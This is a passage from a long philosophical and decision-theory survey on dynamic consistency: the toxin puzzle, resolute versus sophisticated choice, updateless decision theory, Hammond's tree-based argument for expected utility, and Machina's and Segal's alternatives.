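An objector can agree that forming the intention to drink the toxin would be worthwhile and still deny that drinking it is rational. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, returns to his dispute with Gauthier over whether it can be rational to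 do what one knows to be worse for oneself. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, likewise denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational, whether that claim rests on Gauthier's argument or on the idea that intending is a promise to oneself.

Gauthier answers that a theory on which rational people predictably lose the million is worse than one on which they get it. This is a dispute about what to call rational. Everyone agrees that someone who would drink can get the money and that someone who knows they would not drink cannot.

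### Regret and temptation

Michael Bratman thinks that we should often keep our plans, but that we should not drink the toxin. *Faces of Intention* (1999) gives two practical reasons for stable plans. People have too little time and attention to keep deliberating from scratch, and they can coordinate what they do only if they can predict their own actions. Neither reason justifies keeping a plan no matter what. Bratman holds that a clear present judgement in favour of doing something else should normally override the plan.

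Temptation can be an exception. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) gives an example in which you like wine with dinner but also want to work afterwards. You would rather have one glass every evening than two, but each time someone offers you a second glass, you briefly prefer to drink it "just this once". Bratman gives two arguments for refusing. First, your one-glass policy organises your life over time, so it better represents where you stand than a passing preference does. Second, you know that you will regret the extra glass, and someone who makes plans normally cares how they will later view their choices.

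Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, states Bratman's no-regret condition in two parts. When the plan ends, you will be glad if you stuck to the resolution, and you will regret it if you did not. The one-glass policy meets both parts, but drinking the toxin meets neither. If you drink, you end up ill, with a million dollars you would have had anyway. If you don't, you end up rich and well, with nothing to regret. Bratman's planner therefore should not drink. Bratman also holds that you cannot rationally settle on an intention if you expect that you should abandon it when the time comes, so the planner does not get the million.

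The self-torturer, who always prefers one more step of current to stopping, has a clearer reason to keep to his plan. If his preference for one more step is enough to overturn the plan this week, it will be enough next week, and he will end up in agony. He can foresee that he will regret this, so he should stop where he planned to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that he should resist going further, but they disagree about whether to drink the toxin. The order of events explains much of the difference. The self-torturer and the wine drinker benefit from restraint afterwards, whereas the toxin drinker already has the money when the time comes to drink.

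The no-regret condition addresses temptation. It gives the agent no reason to keep a plan that it abandons because of its attitude to risk, as in the coin example. If the agent gambles after tails, it has an 80% chance of winning $420 and being glad, and a 20% chance of getting nothing and regretting the gamble. If it takes the $300, it may have no regrets.

Even as an account of temptation, the condition may demand too much. Holton describes Yuri, who is sure he loves Tonia when he is with her and sure he loves Lara when he is with Lara. He keeps breaking his commitments, and everyone involved would be better off if he stuck to one. But he will regret neither choice if he is contented and both if he is discontented, so either way he fails the condition, although persisting would be rational.

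Resisting other temptations doesn't require resolve. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman imagine someone who browses the web instead of writing an important memo. One more second of browsing never matters, but enough of them will ruin the memo. The person has to stop in good time, whether or not they planned to stop at that moment. Bratman has since moved away from the idea that rational people act against their present preferences, and suggests instead that they come under rational pressure to change those preferences.

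### Compromises between earlier and later selves

McClennen describes resolve as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves, which leaves open how much each should give up. Jaffray explores the possibilities with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds. It values a bet of $100 on red at 33.3, but let it value the same bet on black alone, or on yellow alone, at only 20. With small bonuses of $1 and $2, its problem is as follows:

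```
Start
 ├─ fixed bet ──> $1, plus $100 if (heads and black)
 │                          or (tails and yellow)
 └─ open bet ───> toss a fair coin
                   ├─ heads ──> $100 on red, or
                   │            $2 plus $100 on black
                   └─ tails ──> $100 on red, or
                                $2 plus $100 on yellow
```

The coin cancels out the unknown proportions, so the fixed bet has exactly one chance in three of winning and is worth 34.3. The agent's favourite plan is to take the open bet and then back black after heads and yellow after tails, which has the same chance of winning and is worth 35.3. But after heads it values backing black at only 22, so it would back red instead, and it would also back red after tails. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it values the open bet at only 33.3 and takes the fixed bet, although its favourite plan pays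 $1 more whatever happens.

The case for resolve is strong here because it benefits the later selves too. After the coin lands heads, the resolute agent holds $2 and a bet on black, while the sophisticated agent holds $1 and the same bet. Gauthier's comparison would also favour keeping the plan.

Under Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal, "wise choice", an agent is resolute only in cases like this. Roughly, it works backwards as a sophisticated agent does, but holds to a plan if working backwards would lead it to a dominated one. A wise agent would get 35.3 from the urn. With the coin, it would play safe unless an entrepreneur offered to bind it to its plan for $5. It would then refuse the offer and gamble without being bound. It is odd that the agent can keep to the plan only when it receives an offer it doesn't accept.

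Jaffray starts with a smaller commitment, under which each self takes only steps that belong to some undominated plan. This prevents the agent from paying to return to an earlier position. In the urn example, it rules out the fixed bet, but the later selves still bet on red. The agent gets 33.3, which it initially likes less than the dominated plan it ruled out. Jaffray also shows that steps from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one.

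A more demanding procedure keeps the steps of each plan together:

1. Assign positive probabilities to all the events and find the plan with the highest expected gain, by ordinary backward induction. Repeat this with several other sets of probabilities. None of the resulting plans is dominated.
2. Work backwards through the part of the tree that these plans cover. At each node, consider continuations that come whole from one of the plans and include a choice that a later self has already made. Provisionally keep the one that the agent, with its real preferences, likes best there.
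3. At the start, choose among the surviving plans in the same way.

The final plan is undominated, but it need not be the one the agent liked best at the start, because the agent's later selves helped narrow the set of plans it was chosen from.

Jaffray also allows for selves that obey earlier ones only up to a point. The agent then needs a plan that is good at the start and acceptable to every later self. With the coin, the later self values gambling after tails as a loss of 31.2. The agent can carry out the gamble if that self will accept a loss of 35 for the sake of the plan, but has to play safe if it will accept only 20.

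### Updateless choice

Agent foundations, a field that studies how idealised and artificial agents should reason, has a similar rule. An updateless agent considers policies, each of which specifies what to do in response to anything the agent might learn. It picks the policy that is best according to its initial beliefs and keeps to it. When it learns something new, it works out which part of the policy applies but does not rank the policies again.

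With the coin, an updateless agent that values risk as before would gamble after tails. An expected utility maximiser facing an ordinary tree gains nothing from the rule, because it keeps its plans anyway. The rule makes a difference to such an agent when someone predicts its choices. In a case known as counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks you for, say, $100. After tails, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

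½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950.

After heads, paying only costs you $100. An updateless agent pays.

A resolute agent that had planned to pay would also pay. But it would do so because it had adopted the plan, so it must have considered the problem beforehand. An updateless agent pays even if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed, because its initial beliefs would have favoured a policy that includes paying. DiGiovanni objects in *Against dynamic consistency* that people have applied this reasoning to cases where there was no earlier self who could have wanted to bind the later one. Where there was an earlier self, its intention alone did not bind the later one. If the earlier self had a real way to bind the later one, it should have used it, and then we need no new theory of choice to explain why the later self pays.

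Martín Soto's February 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* led to an exchange about whether the rule makes commitments unnecessary. Soto calls a decision theory dynamically stable if its followers would act the same way whether or not they could commit themselves. The best-known theories fail this test in counterfactual mugging, since their followers would like to commit to paying before the toss but refuse to pay after heads. One commenter pointed out that a sophisticated agent also refuses, yet is dynamically consistent, because it never planned to pay. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, replied that such an agent would still rewrite itself before the toss as one that pays, if it could. The commenter agreed that sophistication might undermine itself in this way, but thought that measuring stability by what a resolute agent would do begged the question.

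Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the rule by arguing that an updateless agent responds to information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to avoid learning anything. Soto accepted this description but objected that the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions should depend on what it learns. Letting them depend on more information helps the agent adapt to its circumstances but means others can exploit it, while with less it may clash with agents that began with different beliefs and committed themselves to incompatible policies. An updateless agent can do without separate commitments only because it makes all its choices from the point of view it had when it knew least.

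### What makes a resolution hold

Adopting a plan can make it executable only if some effect of the decision lasts until the later node. DiGiovanni mentions someone who works up the will to go to the gym and, once there, finds it easier to exercise than to go home. Similarly, a person who has promised to keep a secret may be unwilling to tell it even when nobody would find out, so neither person needs to act against a present preference.

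A resolution can also gain force from later ones. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) recommends what the psychologist George Ainslie calls private side bets, in which the agent stakes something of its own on keeping its word. For example, an agent might believe that if it gives in now it will give in next time, and that if it holds out now it will hold out next time. Suppose the agent that gives later rewards half weight, and so prefers 6 today to 10 tomorrow, has this belief and will face the same choice again. Taking the smaller reward both times is worth 6 + 3 = 9, and waiting both times is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so it waits.

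Holton asks whether such beliefs are accurate. An agent that knows which choice is its last has no later choices to protect, so it will take the 6 whatever it did before. If it foresees this, the side bet gives it no reason to refuse the 6 at the previous choice either, and so on back to the first. The side bet therefore works best when the agent does not know when the series will end. It does not help someone who will meet the billionaire only once, unless breaking this resolution would weaken others that matter to them.

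Resolve does not have to be perfect to be useful, but weak resolve can be worse than none. Suppose that the agent with the coin will keep to its plan after tails with probability q, and otherwise take the $300. If it treats its own steadiness as one more chance event, its prospect before the toss is worth

330 − 12q + 22.2q².

With q = 1 this is the full 340.2, but with q = ½ it is 329.55, slightly less than the agent would get by planning to play safe. Trying to be resolute is better than planning to play safe only if q is above about 54%, and the agent is right to turn down a sure $335 in place of the coin game only if q is at least about 82%.

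## The argument from consistent choice in trees to expected utility

Unlike an expected utility maximiser, an agent with the Allais preferences needs some way of coping with its own later choices. In 1988 Peter Hammond built an argument for expected utility theory on this difference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed the independence axiom, but Hammond derived it, along with completeness and transitivity, from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. According to Levi, Hammond hoped to resolve much of the controversy over these axioms by showing what follows from the "almost unquestioned" idea that we value acts by their consequences.

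### The premises

The theorem concerns a rule that tells an agent which actions are acceptable at each choice node. The rule may accept several actions at a node, but it always accepts at least one. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, places four conditions on it:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that could be built from the given outcomes, as long as every branch at a chance node has a positive probability.
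2. Separability: at any node, the rule accepts the same actions as it would if the continuation from that node were the whole tree. Hammond calls this "consistency".
3. Tree equivalence: if two trees make the same gambles available, the rule leads to the same gambles in both, however different their shapes. Hammond calls this "consequentialism".
4. Continuity: if an action is acceptable in a series of trees that differ only in their probabilities, it is still acceptable in the tree that the series approaches.

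Each plan available in a tree yields a gamble. Let F be the set of these gambles. By tree equivalence, the gambles that the agent may end up with depend only on F, so we can call them C(F). The principle of reduction is built into this notation, because F records only the final probabilities and not the stages that produce them.

### Independence from a two-stage tree

Let x, y and z be any gambles, with x different from y, and let p be a positive probability below 1. The proof of independence uses this tree:

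```
Chance
 ├─ probability p ──────> choose
 │                         ├─ x
 │                         └─ y
 └─ probability 1 − p ──> z
```

Suppose that x is acceptable when the agent simply chooses between x and y. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By unrestricted domain, the rule also covers the two-stage tree.
2. By separability, x is acceptable at the choice node of the two-stage tree, because the continuation there is the simple choice between x and y. The agent may therefore end up with the gamble px + (1 − p)z.
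3. Now consider a third tree, in which the agent chooses at the start between px + (1 − p)z and py + (1 − p)z and has no later choices. It offers the same two gambles as the two-stage tree. By tree equivalence, px + (1 − p)z is acceptable there too.

The steps also work in reverse. If px + (1 − p)z is acceptable in the third tree, the agent may end up with it in the two-stage tree. It can do so only by choosing x, so x is acceptable at the choice node and in the simple choice. Writing x ≽ y when x is acceptable from a choice between x and y, we have

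x ≽ y if and only if px + (1 − p)z ≽ py + (1 − p)z,

which is the independence axiom.

The coin example has the same form, with $300 as x, the 80% chance of $420 as y, a sure $420 as z, and p = ½. The agent with the risk function p² prefers $300 to the gamble in a simple choice, but it prefers the plan to gamble when it is offered the two whole plans before the toss. It must therefore violate a premise, and which one depends on what it does after tails.

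### From an ordering to expected utility

The ordering comes from trees without chance nodes. The relation ≽ is complete because the rule always accepts something from a pair. To prove transitivity, take any finite menu that includes x and y. Let the agent either take one of the other items straight away or move on to a choice between x and y. Two facts follow from separability and tree equivalence:

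- If x is acceptable from the whole menu, it is acceptable to move on and then choose x. Hence x ≽ y.
- If x is acceptable from the whole menu and y ≽ x, it is also acceptable to move on and then choose y. Hence y is acceptable from the whole menu.

Now suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and let the menu be {x, y, z}. At least one of the three is acceptable. If z is acceptable, so is y, and if y is acceptable, so is x. Therefore x is acceptable in every case, which implies that x ≽ z.

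This requirement is stricter than the test that the agent reach only outcomes it would have picked from the full menu. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples could pass that test by accepting any fruit from a full bowl. But they fail Hammond's premises, because if the tree offers an apple first, and a banana or cherries later, they never end up with cherries, which they would have accepted from the bowl.

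Completeness is easy to satisfy. When the rule accepts both x and y, the theorem treats them as equally good, even if the agent finds them impossible to compare and picks one arbitrarily. Discussing Grilo's (2026) summary, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the theorem shows only how we can represent an agent's behaviour, not that an agent comparing its options ought to have complete preferences.

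The objection is sound, but the theorem still excludes many agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose that someone cannot rank a flat by the sea against a flat near work, even when the sea flat's rent is cut by $10. Offered all three options at once, they would accept the flat near work or the cheaper sea flat, but never the sea flat at full rent. Now suppose that a tree offers the cheaper sea flat first, and the other two only if they turn it down. If they are allowed to turn it down, they could end up with the sea flat at full rent, since they cannot rank it against the flat near work. If they are not allowed to, they can never reach the flat near work. Neither rule leads to exactly the two options they would accept from the full menu.

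An agent can satisfy the first three premises without maximising expected utility. Suppose a patient always wants the treatment with the greatest chance of full recovery, and considers the chance of partial recovery only to break ties. Treatment A gives a 50% chance of full recovery and otherwise partial recovery. Treatment B gives a slightly higher chance of full recovery and otherwise none. The patient picks B however small its advantage, but switches to A when the advantage disappears. This ordering satisfies independence, yet no utility function represents it, because no finite value for full recovery is large enough to make every such advantage outweigh the lost chance of partial recovery.

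Continuity excludes such preferences. It allows us to match each outcome y with an equally good lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Let v(y) be the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, replacing an outcome in a gamble with its matching lottery leaves the gamble equally good. Once we have replaced every outcome, only the best and the worst remain, and the chance of the best is

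Σ p(y) v(y),

where p(y) is the probability of y in the original gamble. Independence also implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is better. The agent therefore ranks gambles by this sum, which is their expected utility.

The converse also holds. For any complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence, the rule that accepts every action that keeps a best available gamble within reach meets the first three premises. Hammond's conditions therefore place no restrictions on the agent beyond the ones derived here.

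### Branches with probability zero

The restriction to positive probabilities is essential. If p were 0 in the two-stage tree, the agent would get z whatever it would have done at the choice node. The plans to choose x and to choose y would have the same consequences, so an agent that judged plans by their consequences would find both acceptable. By separability, x and y would then both be acceptable in a simple choice. Since x and y could be any two gambles, the agent would have to find all gambles equally good.

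Hammond therefore removes branches with probability zero before the analysis begins. This matters little when one person is deciding alone, but it is a problem in game theory. To check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, we have to ask how the other players would respond if someone departed from it, and in equilibrium such departures have probability zero.

Hammond's *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives these branches an infinitesimal probability ε, positive but smaller than every positive real number. Suppose that two plans are both worth 10 unless an event of probability ε occurs, in which case the first is worth 5 and the second 2. Their expected utilities are 10 − 5ε and 10 − 8ε. The agent prefers the first plan, but any difference in the real-number part of expected utility would outweigh this difference of 3ε. The independence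 proof still works, but deriving this form of expected utility requires an extra premise that relates choices with infinitesimal probabilities to choices with ordinary ones.

### Two meanings of dynamic consistency

Most authors call an agent dynamically consistent if it does what it planned to do. In a 1976 abstract, reproduced in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, Hammond likewise described inconsistency as meaning that actual choices are likely to depart from planned ones. But the "consistency" in the 1988 theorem concerns only behaviour. It compares what the agent does at a node with what it would do if the same continuation were the whole tree. Mark Machina calls this condition "consequentialism", which is Hammond's name for tree equivalence.

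The agents in the coin example show the difference:

| Agent | Follows its plan | Satisfies separability | Satisfies tree equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Yes | No |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resolute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected utility maximiser | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The naive and sophisticated agents both take the $300 after tails, as they would if that were the only choice they faced, so they meet Hammond's consistency condition. They violate tree equivalence, because both would gamble if they had to choose between whole plans before the toss. The sophisticated agent never abandons a plan, so the argument does not show that every agent who violates independence is dynamically inconsistent in the usual sense.

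Separability excludes the resolute agent instead. This agent gambles after tails because that was its plan, but would take the $300 if offered the same choice on its own. Hammond considers separability "almost tautological" because once the agent reaches a node, it faces only the rest of the tree, and an earlier recommendation about that node no longer matters.

This way of describing the problem rules out resolve. A continuation does not include the plan that brought the agent there, so a rule defined on continuations cannot depend on that plan. We would still need a reason to think that the agent's choice should not depend on it.

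Hammond answers that resolutions should be included in the outcomes if they matter. Taking $300 in breach of a resolution would then be a different outcome from taking $300 without breaching one, and a resolute agent could satisfy separability. Amartya Sen argues that even a broad account of consequences can leave out something relevant to whether an act is right. Hammond likewise replies that anything missing can be added to the consequences. He accepts that such additions eventually turn the principle into a tautology, since it has content only relative to a definite list of outcomes.

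A longer list of outcomes also makes unrestricted domain harder to accept, because the rule has to cover trees that attach any outcome to the end of any path. One such tree would attach "$300 in breach of a resolution" to a path on which the agent never made a resolution. It is unclear what choosing that outcome would mean, let alone whether the agent should prefer it to something else. This problem disappears if money is the only outcome, but then the resolute agent can say that the list omits something it cares about.

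### Which principles support which axiom

Hammond's premises combine principles that someone might want to accept or reject separately. *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), another chapter of McClennen's book, identifies several of these principles in Hammond's framework, including reduction and the idea that a tree's structure makes no difference. Robin Cubitt went further in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory* (1996), where he defined preferences in terms of choice and showed that independence and ordering depend on different requirements.

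In *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond and Horst Zank take up three of these principles and derive them from a single condition on whole trees and continuations:

- Separability, which Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, describe as independence from both the past and eventualities that can no longer happen.
- Dynamic consistency in the usual sense, so that the agent's planned and actual choices agree.
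- Reduction of sequential choice, so that choosing in several steps, with no chance event in between, comes to the same as making one choice from everything on offer.

Independence also needs von Neumann and Morgenstern's reduction of compound lotteries. Going through the two proofs with these four principles shows where each is needed:

| Principle | Proof of independence | Proof of ordering |
|---|---|---|
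| Separability | Needed | Needed |
| Dynamic consistency | Needed | Needed |
| Reduction of compound lotteries | Needed | Not needed |
| Reduction of sequential choice | Not needed | Needed |

To derive independence, suppose that the agent prefers x to y. Separability implies that it still prefers x at the choice node of the two-stage tree. Dynamic consistency then implies that, before the chance event, it prefers the plan of choosing x to the plan of choosing y. Given reduction of compound lotteries, it therefore prefers px + (1 − p)z to py + (1 − p)z. This argument does not need reduction of sequential choice, because the tree has only one choice node. The trees used to establish the ordering have several choice nodes but no chance nodes, so that part of the argument does not need reduction of compound lotteries.

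An agent can therefore choose consistently in one set of trees and fail to in the other. The agent with the coin has a complete and transitive ranking of gambles, and chooses consistently in trees without chance nodes. Another agent has two utility functions and rejects an option only if another available gamble has a higher expected utility on both. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which of them, if either, is better on both functions, so this agent satisfies independence. But it fails the ordering trees in the same way as the person choosing a flat.

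Hammond's earlier work also separates the two results. An abstract in the University of Warwick list reports that in 1977, without considering risk, Hammond asked when one-off choices among policies can be expanded into consistent choices in any tree. He found that, for an individual, this is possible only if the choices correspond to an ordering. Most critics of expected utility accept the ordering and dispute independence, though Hammond names Isaac Levi, Teddy Seidenfeld and Truman Bewley as notable exceptions.

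### Avoiding predictable regret

Hammond (2022) later restated the argument in terms of regret, in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. He illustrates it with a story Leonard Savage told after finding that his own answers to Allais's questions violated independence. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio. The buyer is inclined to take the radio because the difference looks small beside the price of the car. On reflection, he realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for a car he already owned, and that his inclination is a mistake.

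Regret here concerns a mistake that the agent could have recognised beforehand, so losing a sensible bet does not count. For each event, Hammond starts with the agent's preferences between pairs of gambles, which show whether either gamble would be regrettable to choose and, if so, which one. These preferences are "prerational" if some rule of behaviour could agree with them whenever only two gambles are available and avoid regrettable consequences in every finite tree and every continuation.

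No such rule exists in the coin example, because whatever it prescribes after tails leads to a regrettable consequence in either the continuation or the whole tree. After tails, the agent prefers $300 to the gamble, so gambling is regrettable in the continuation. Before the toss, it prefers the plan to gamble, so taking the $300 is regrettable in the whole tree.

Hammond proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strong form of Savage's sure-thing principle for events without given probabilities. If preferences are also continuous and some further conditions on the outcomes hold, the agent must maximise expected utility using its own probabilities. Every state in the model must then have a positive probability, because the theorem excludes events that the agent could ignore.

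The restatement requires less of the agent's conduct than the 1988 version, because a suitable rule only has to exist and the agent need not follow it. The argument therefore applies directly to preferences, including those of someone who has never faced a complicated tree. But the definition of prerationality still requires the consequences of behaviour to depend only on the gambles available in each tree and continuation. A resolute agent can deny that gambling after tails becomes a mistake just because $300 looks better once the plan is ignored, so calling the gamble "regrettable" assumes what that agent disputes.

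### Trees too large to model

In the 1992 paper, Hammond uses chess to show that an ideal can exist without anyone being able to find it. Each player has an optimal strategy, but the game is far too complicated for anyone to work it out. Players instead look a limited number of moves ahead and judge how promising the resulting positions are.

In the January 2026 paper that draws Ulysses's story as four trees, Hammond builds a theory around this practice. The agent cuts its tree short and gives each place where it stops a subjective evaluation instead of a final outcome. It can then maximise the expected value of these evaluations, much as chess programs do. Each decision rules out some branches, so the agent can put more effort into extending the rest of the tree before the next decision. Hammond calls a tree "enlivened" if it grows in ways the agent could not have modelled.

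This limits what a real agent can conclude from the 1988 theorem, but it does not affect the proof, which concerns finite trees whose outcomes are given. Suppose a player evaluates a position at 0.6, then looks two moves further and revises this to 0.3. The player may then change plans, while maximising expected value correctly in both trees. The theorem's premises connect a tree with its own continuations, and the enlarged tree is not a continuation of the first. Hammond also warns that if a model omits important possibilities, an agent can maximise expected utility within it and still suffer a disaster.

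### What the theorem establishes

Hammond proved that if a rule for choosing covers every finite tree with positive probabilities, satisfies separability and tree equivalence, and is continuous, then the agent's choices maximise expected utility over the outcomes as described. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise, but the proof gives no reason to accept all of them.

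Hammond defends unrestricted domain by arguing that a theory limited to some trees could not handle every problem that might arise. A critic can reply that some trees describe situations that could not happen, especially once outcomes include resolutions and regrets. The patient who puts full recovery first can reject continuity, and a resolute agent can reject separability. A sophisticated agent can reject tree equivalence, because it cares whether it can settle a choice now or has to leave it to a later self with different preferences. To show that rejecting these conditions is irrational, a defender of expected utility needs a further argument, for example that agents who reject them can be led into a sure loss.

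## Preferences that violate independence without abandoning plans

An agent that violates the independence axiom can still carry out its plans, but to be sure of doing so it must give up separability or reduction. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) restates Hammond's theorem for agents whose ranking of gambles is complete, transitive and continuous. When such an agent accepts both separability and reduction, it can always act on the plan it likes best if and only if it satisfies independence.

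A sophisticated agent gives up the agreement, because it never starts a favourite plan that it would later abandon. Lotito describes Edi Karni and Zvi Safra's theory of "behavioural consistency" as extending this approach to choices under risk. In the coin example, their agent chooses the safe plan even though it prefers the plan to gamble. An agent that instead gives up separability or reduction can carry out its favourite plan.

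### Risks already borne

A resolute agent violates separability because it has adopted a plan. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, proposed that an agent's preferences at a node can also depend on the risks it ran on the way there. Let V be the function by which the agent ranks whole gambles at the start. Suppose it reaches a node that had probability p, and let z be what it would have received on the branches that did not come about. It then ranks each possible continuation x by

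V(px + (1 − p)z).

In other words, the agent applies its original preferences to the whole original gamble and holds the unrealised branches fixed.

In the coin example, p is ½ and z is the $420 for heads. After tails, taking the $300 therefore counts as 330 and gambling as 340.2, so the agent gambles as planned. If heads had paid nothing, the values would be 75 and 67.2, and the agent would take the $300, again as planned. Under this rule, the agent's favourite plan remains its favourite in any tree, because if another continuation ranked higher at a node, the plan containing it would have ranked higher at the start too.

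For an expected utility maximiser, the formula equals pV(x) + (1 − p)V(z). The second term is the same for every x, so the rule doesn't change how the agent ranks the options. For the agent with the coin, the value of the gamble after tails depends on what heads would have paid. The gamble is worth a sure $313.60 if heads would have paid $420, but only $268.80 if heads would have paid nothing.

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat that she cannot divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either. This violates independence, which requires that if giving the treat to Abigail is as good as giving it to Benjamin, then an even chance of either must be as good as giving it to Benjamin for certain.

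In Machina's example, a mother tosses a coin to decide whether Abigail or Benjamin gets a treat, and Abigail wins. Benjamin objects that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. If her preferences satisfied separability, he would be right, and whoever lost the next toss could make the same objection. She refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

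To see how the formula supports her, suppose that a chance q of the treat is worth 2q − q² to a child, so that half a chance is worth 0.75, and that she adds up the two children's values. She holds fixed that Benjamin would have had the treat after tails:

| What she does after heads | Abigail's overall chance | Benjamin's overall chance | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it to Abigail | ½ | ½ | 1.5 |
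| Tosses again | ¼ | ¾ | 1.375 |
| Gives it to Benjamin | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson answer Benjamin's objection by saying that a second toss would give him a three-quarters chance of the treat overall and Abigail one-quarter. They also accept a simpler explanation, that the treat belongs to Abigail once the coin has landed.

The calculation depends on what the mother would have done after tails. If she had never settled this, she could not use Machina's formula to decide whom to favour now, because giving the treat to Abigail is best only if Benjamin would have had it after tails. An agent may therefore still need a plan when the unrealised branches contain choices.

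### Where the tree began

Many people find it hard to see why a branch that can no longer happen should matter. After tails, the agent cannot win the heads prize. Yet if it then learned that it had misread the rules and heads would have paid nothing, it would switch from the gamble to the $300.

Machina replies that a risk the agent has borne has been consumed but can still matter. What you ate yesterday can reasonably affect what you want for dinner today. But you actually ate yesterday's meal, while the agent with the coin never received the $420. The mother can say that Benjamin has already had a fair chance and that tossing again would give him more than a fair one. It is much less clear what the agent still has from a prize it failed to win.

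A more practical difficulty is that the agent must know where its tree began. Suppose that an earlier toss could have ended the game with a payment of $300, and that the agent reached the coin example only because this did not happen. After tails in the second toss, its preference depends on how far back it looks:

| The agent counts risks from | Value of $300 | Value of the gamble | It prefers |
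|---|---|---|---|
| The choice itself | 300 | 268.8 | $300 |
| The second toss | 330 | 340.2 | Gamble |
| The first toss | 307.5 | 295.05 | $300 |

Applied strictly, the rule requires an agent to remember every risk it has ever run. If old risks lose their influence over time, as a defender of the rule might suggest, a risk may matter less when the agent carries out its plan than when it made the plan. The agent's ranking of its options can then change, and it may abandon the plan. The rule guarantees consistency only if the agent keeps counting risks from the same starting point.

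### Describing outcomes more fully

The mother might not violate independence. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is arguably a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". If the fair outcomes are better, an expected utility maximiser would also toss the coin. She would then keep to the result without considering the other branch, because a second toss would replace a fair outcome with an unfair one.

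Bradley and Stefánsson note that this description restores separability, at least formally, but that it must also apply to the one-off version of the problem. Otherwise the two versions would contain different outcomes and reduction would fail. They don't choose between the descriptions, because the mother keeps her plan under either one.

People with the Allais preferences can defend them in a similar way. They can say that getting nothing with extra disappointment is a different outcome from getting nothing without it, so their preferences can be rational without violating the axiom. Elliott Thornley gave this familiar defence in reply to *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, which argues that the preferences are rational and that we should give up the axiom. The essay answers that if this move is always allowed, no possible behaviour could violate the axiom.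 It objects to the axiom as people apply it to money, consumption or lives saved.

If nothing limits how outcomes are described, the independence axiom rules out no choices, because a theorist could label each outcome with the gamble it came from and the options the agent turned down, and then assign it whatever utility fits the agent's choice.

John Broome limits the redescribing of outcomes by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. On this view, independence rules out some preferences, but we have to decide what it is rational to care about before we can apply it. Whether the Allais preferences violate the axiom depends on whether disappointment is a good reason for them, which the axiom itself can't settle.

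We can also ask for evidence that the agent cares about the added feature. One reader of the essay suggested repeating the Allais choices with the winnings going to a charity, and never telling the chooser what it received. Anyone who still made the usual choices could not be trying to avoid their own disappointment at the result.

Regret avoidance does not explain the preferences of the agent with the coin either. When heads pays $420, the agent prefers the plan to gamble, even though it could end up with nothing after giving up a guaranteed $300. When heads pays nothing, the agent prefers the safe plan, even though that plan does not guarantee any money. A wish to avoid regret would push the agent toward the opposite choice in both cases.

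### Gambles in one stage or several

Uzi Segal's theory drops reduction, so in the coin example the agent may value the plan to gamble differently from a single draw with a 90% chance of $420. The agent works backward. It replaces each later gamble with the sure amount it finds equally good, then values the earlier gamble as if it paid those amounts.

After tails, the agent finds the 80% chance of $420 as good as a sure $268.80. Before the toss, the plan to gamble is therefore like an even chance of $420 or $268.80, which is worth

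268.8 + 0.5² × (420 − 268.8) = 306.6.

The safe plan is still worth 330, so the agent plans to take the $300 after tails and does so. Unlike Karni and Safra's agent, it doesn't regard this as second best. Its later preferences cannot conflict with its plan, because replacing any later gamble with one it will then prefer also makes the whole plan more valuable to it from the start.

This agent satisfies independence for gambles that unfold in stages but violates it for gambles decided by a single draw. If a single draw decided the outcome, it would still value a 90% chance of $420 at 340.2 and an even chance of $420 or $300 at 330.

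Etchart-Vincent finds nothing irrational in Segal's approach but considers it awkward to use, because we can no longer analyse a tree by multiplying the probabilities along its branches. We also have to decide what counts as a stage. Suppose the agent has an even chance of winning $420, then another even chance if it fails, and then a 60% chance if it fails again. Its overall chance of winning is still 90%, but the gamble is now worth only 268.8. It would be strange if a raffle became less valuable whenever the agent thought of turning the drum, drawing a ticket and reading the number as separate steps.

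Economists face a related choice when they model saving and investment. Kubler and colleagues point out that the standard models cannot combine three properties: people keep their plans, their attitude to risk is separate from their attitude to time, and they are indifferent to when a risk is resolved. An economist who wants the first two must accept that people care about when they receive news, even if they cannot act on it.

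### How far a theory can depart from expected utility

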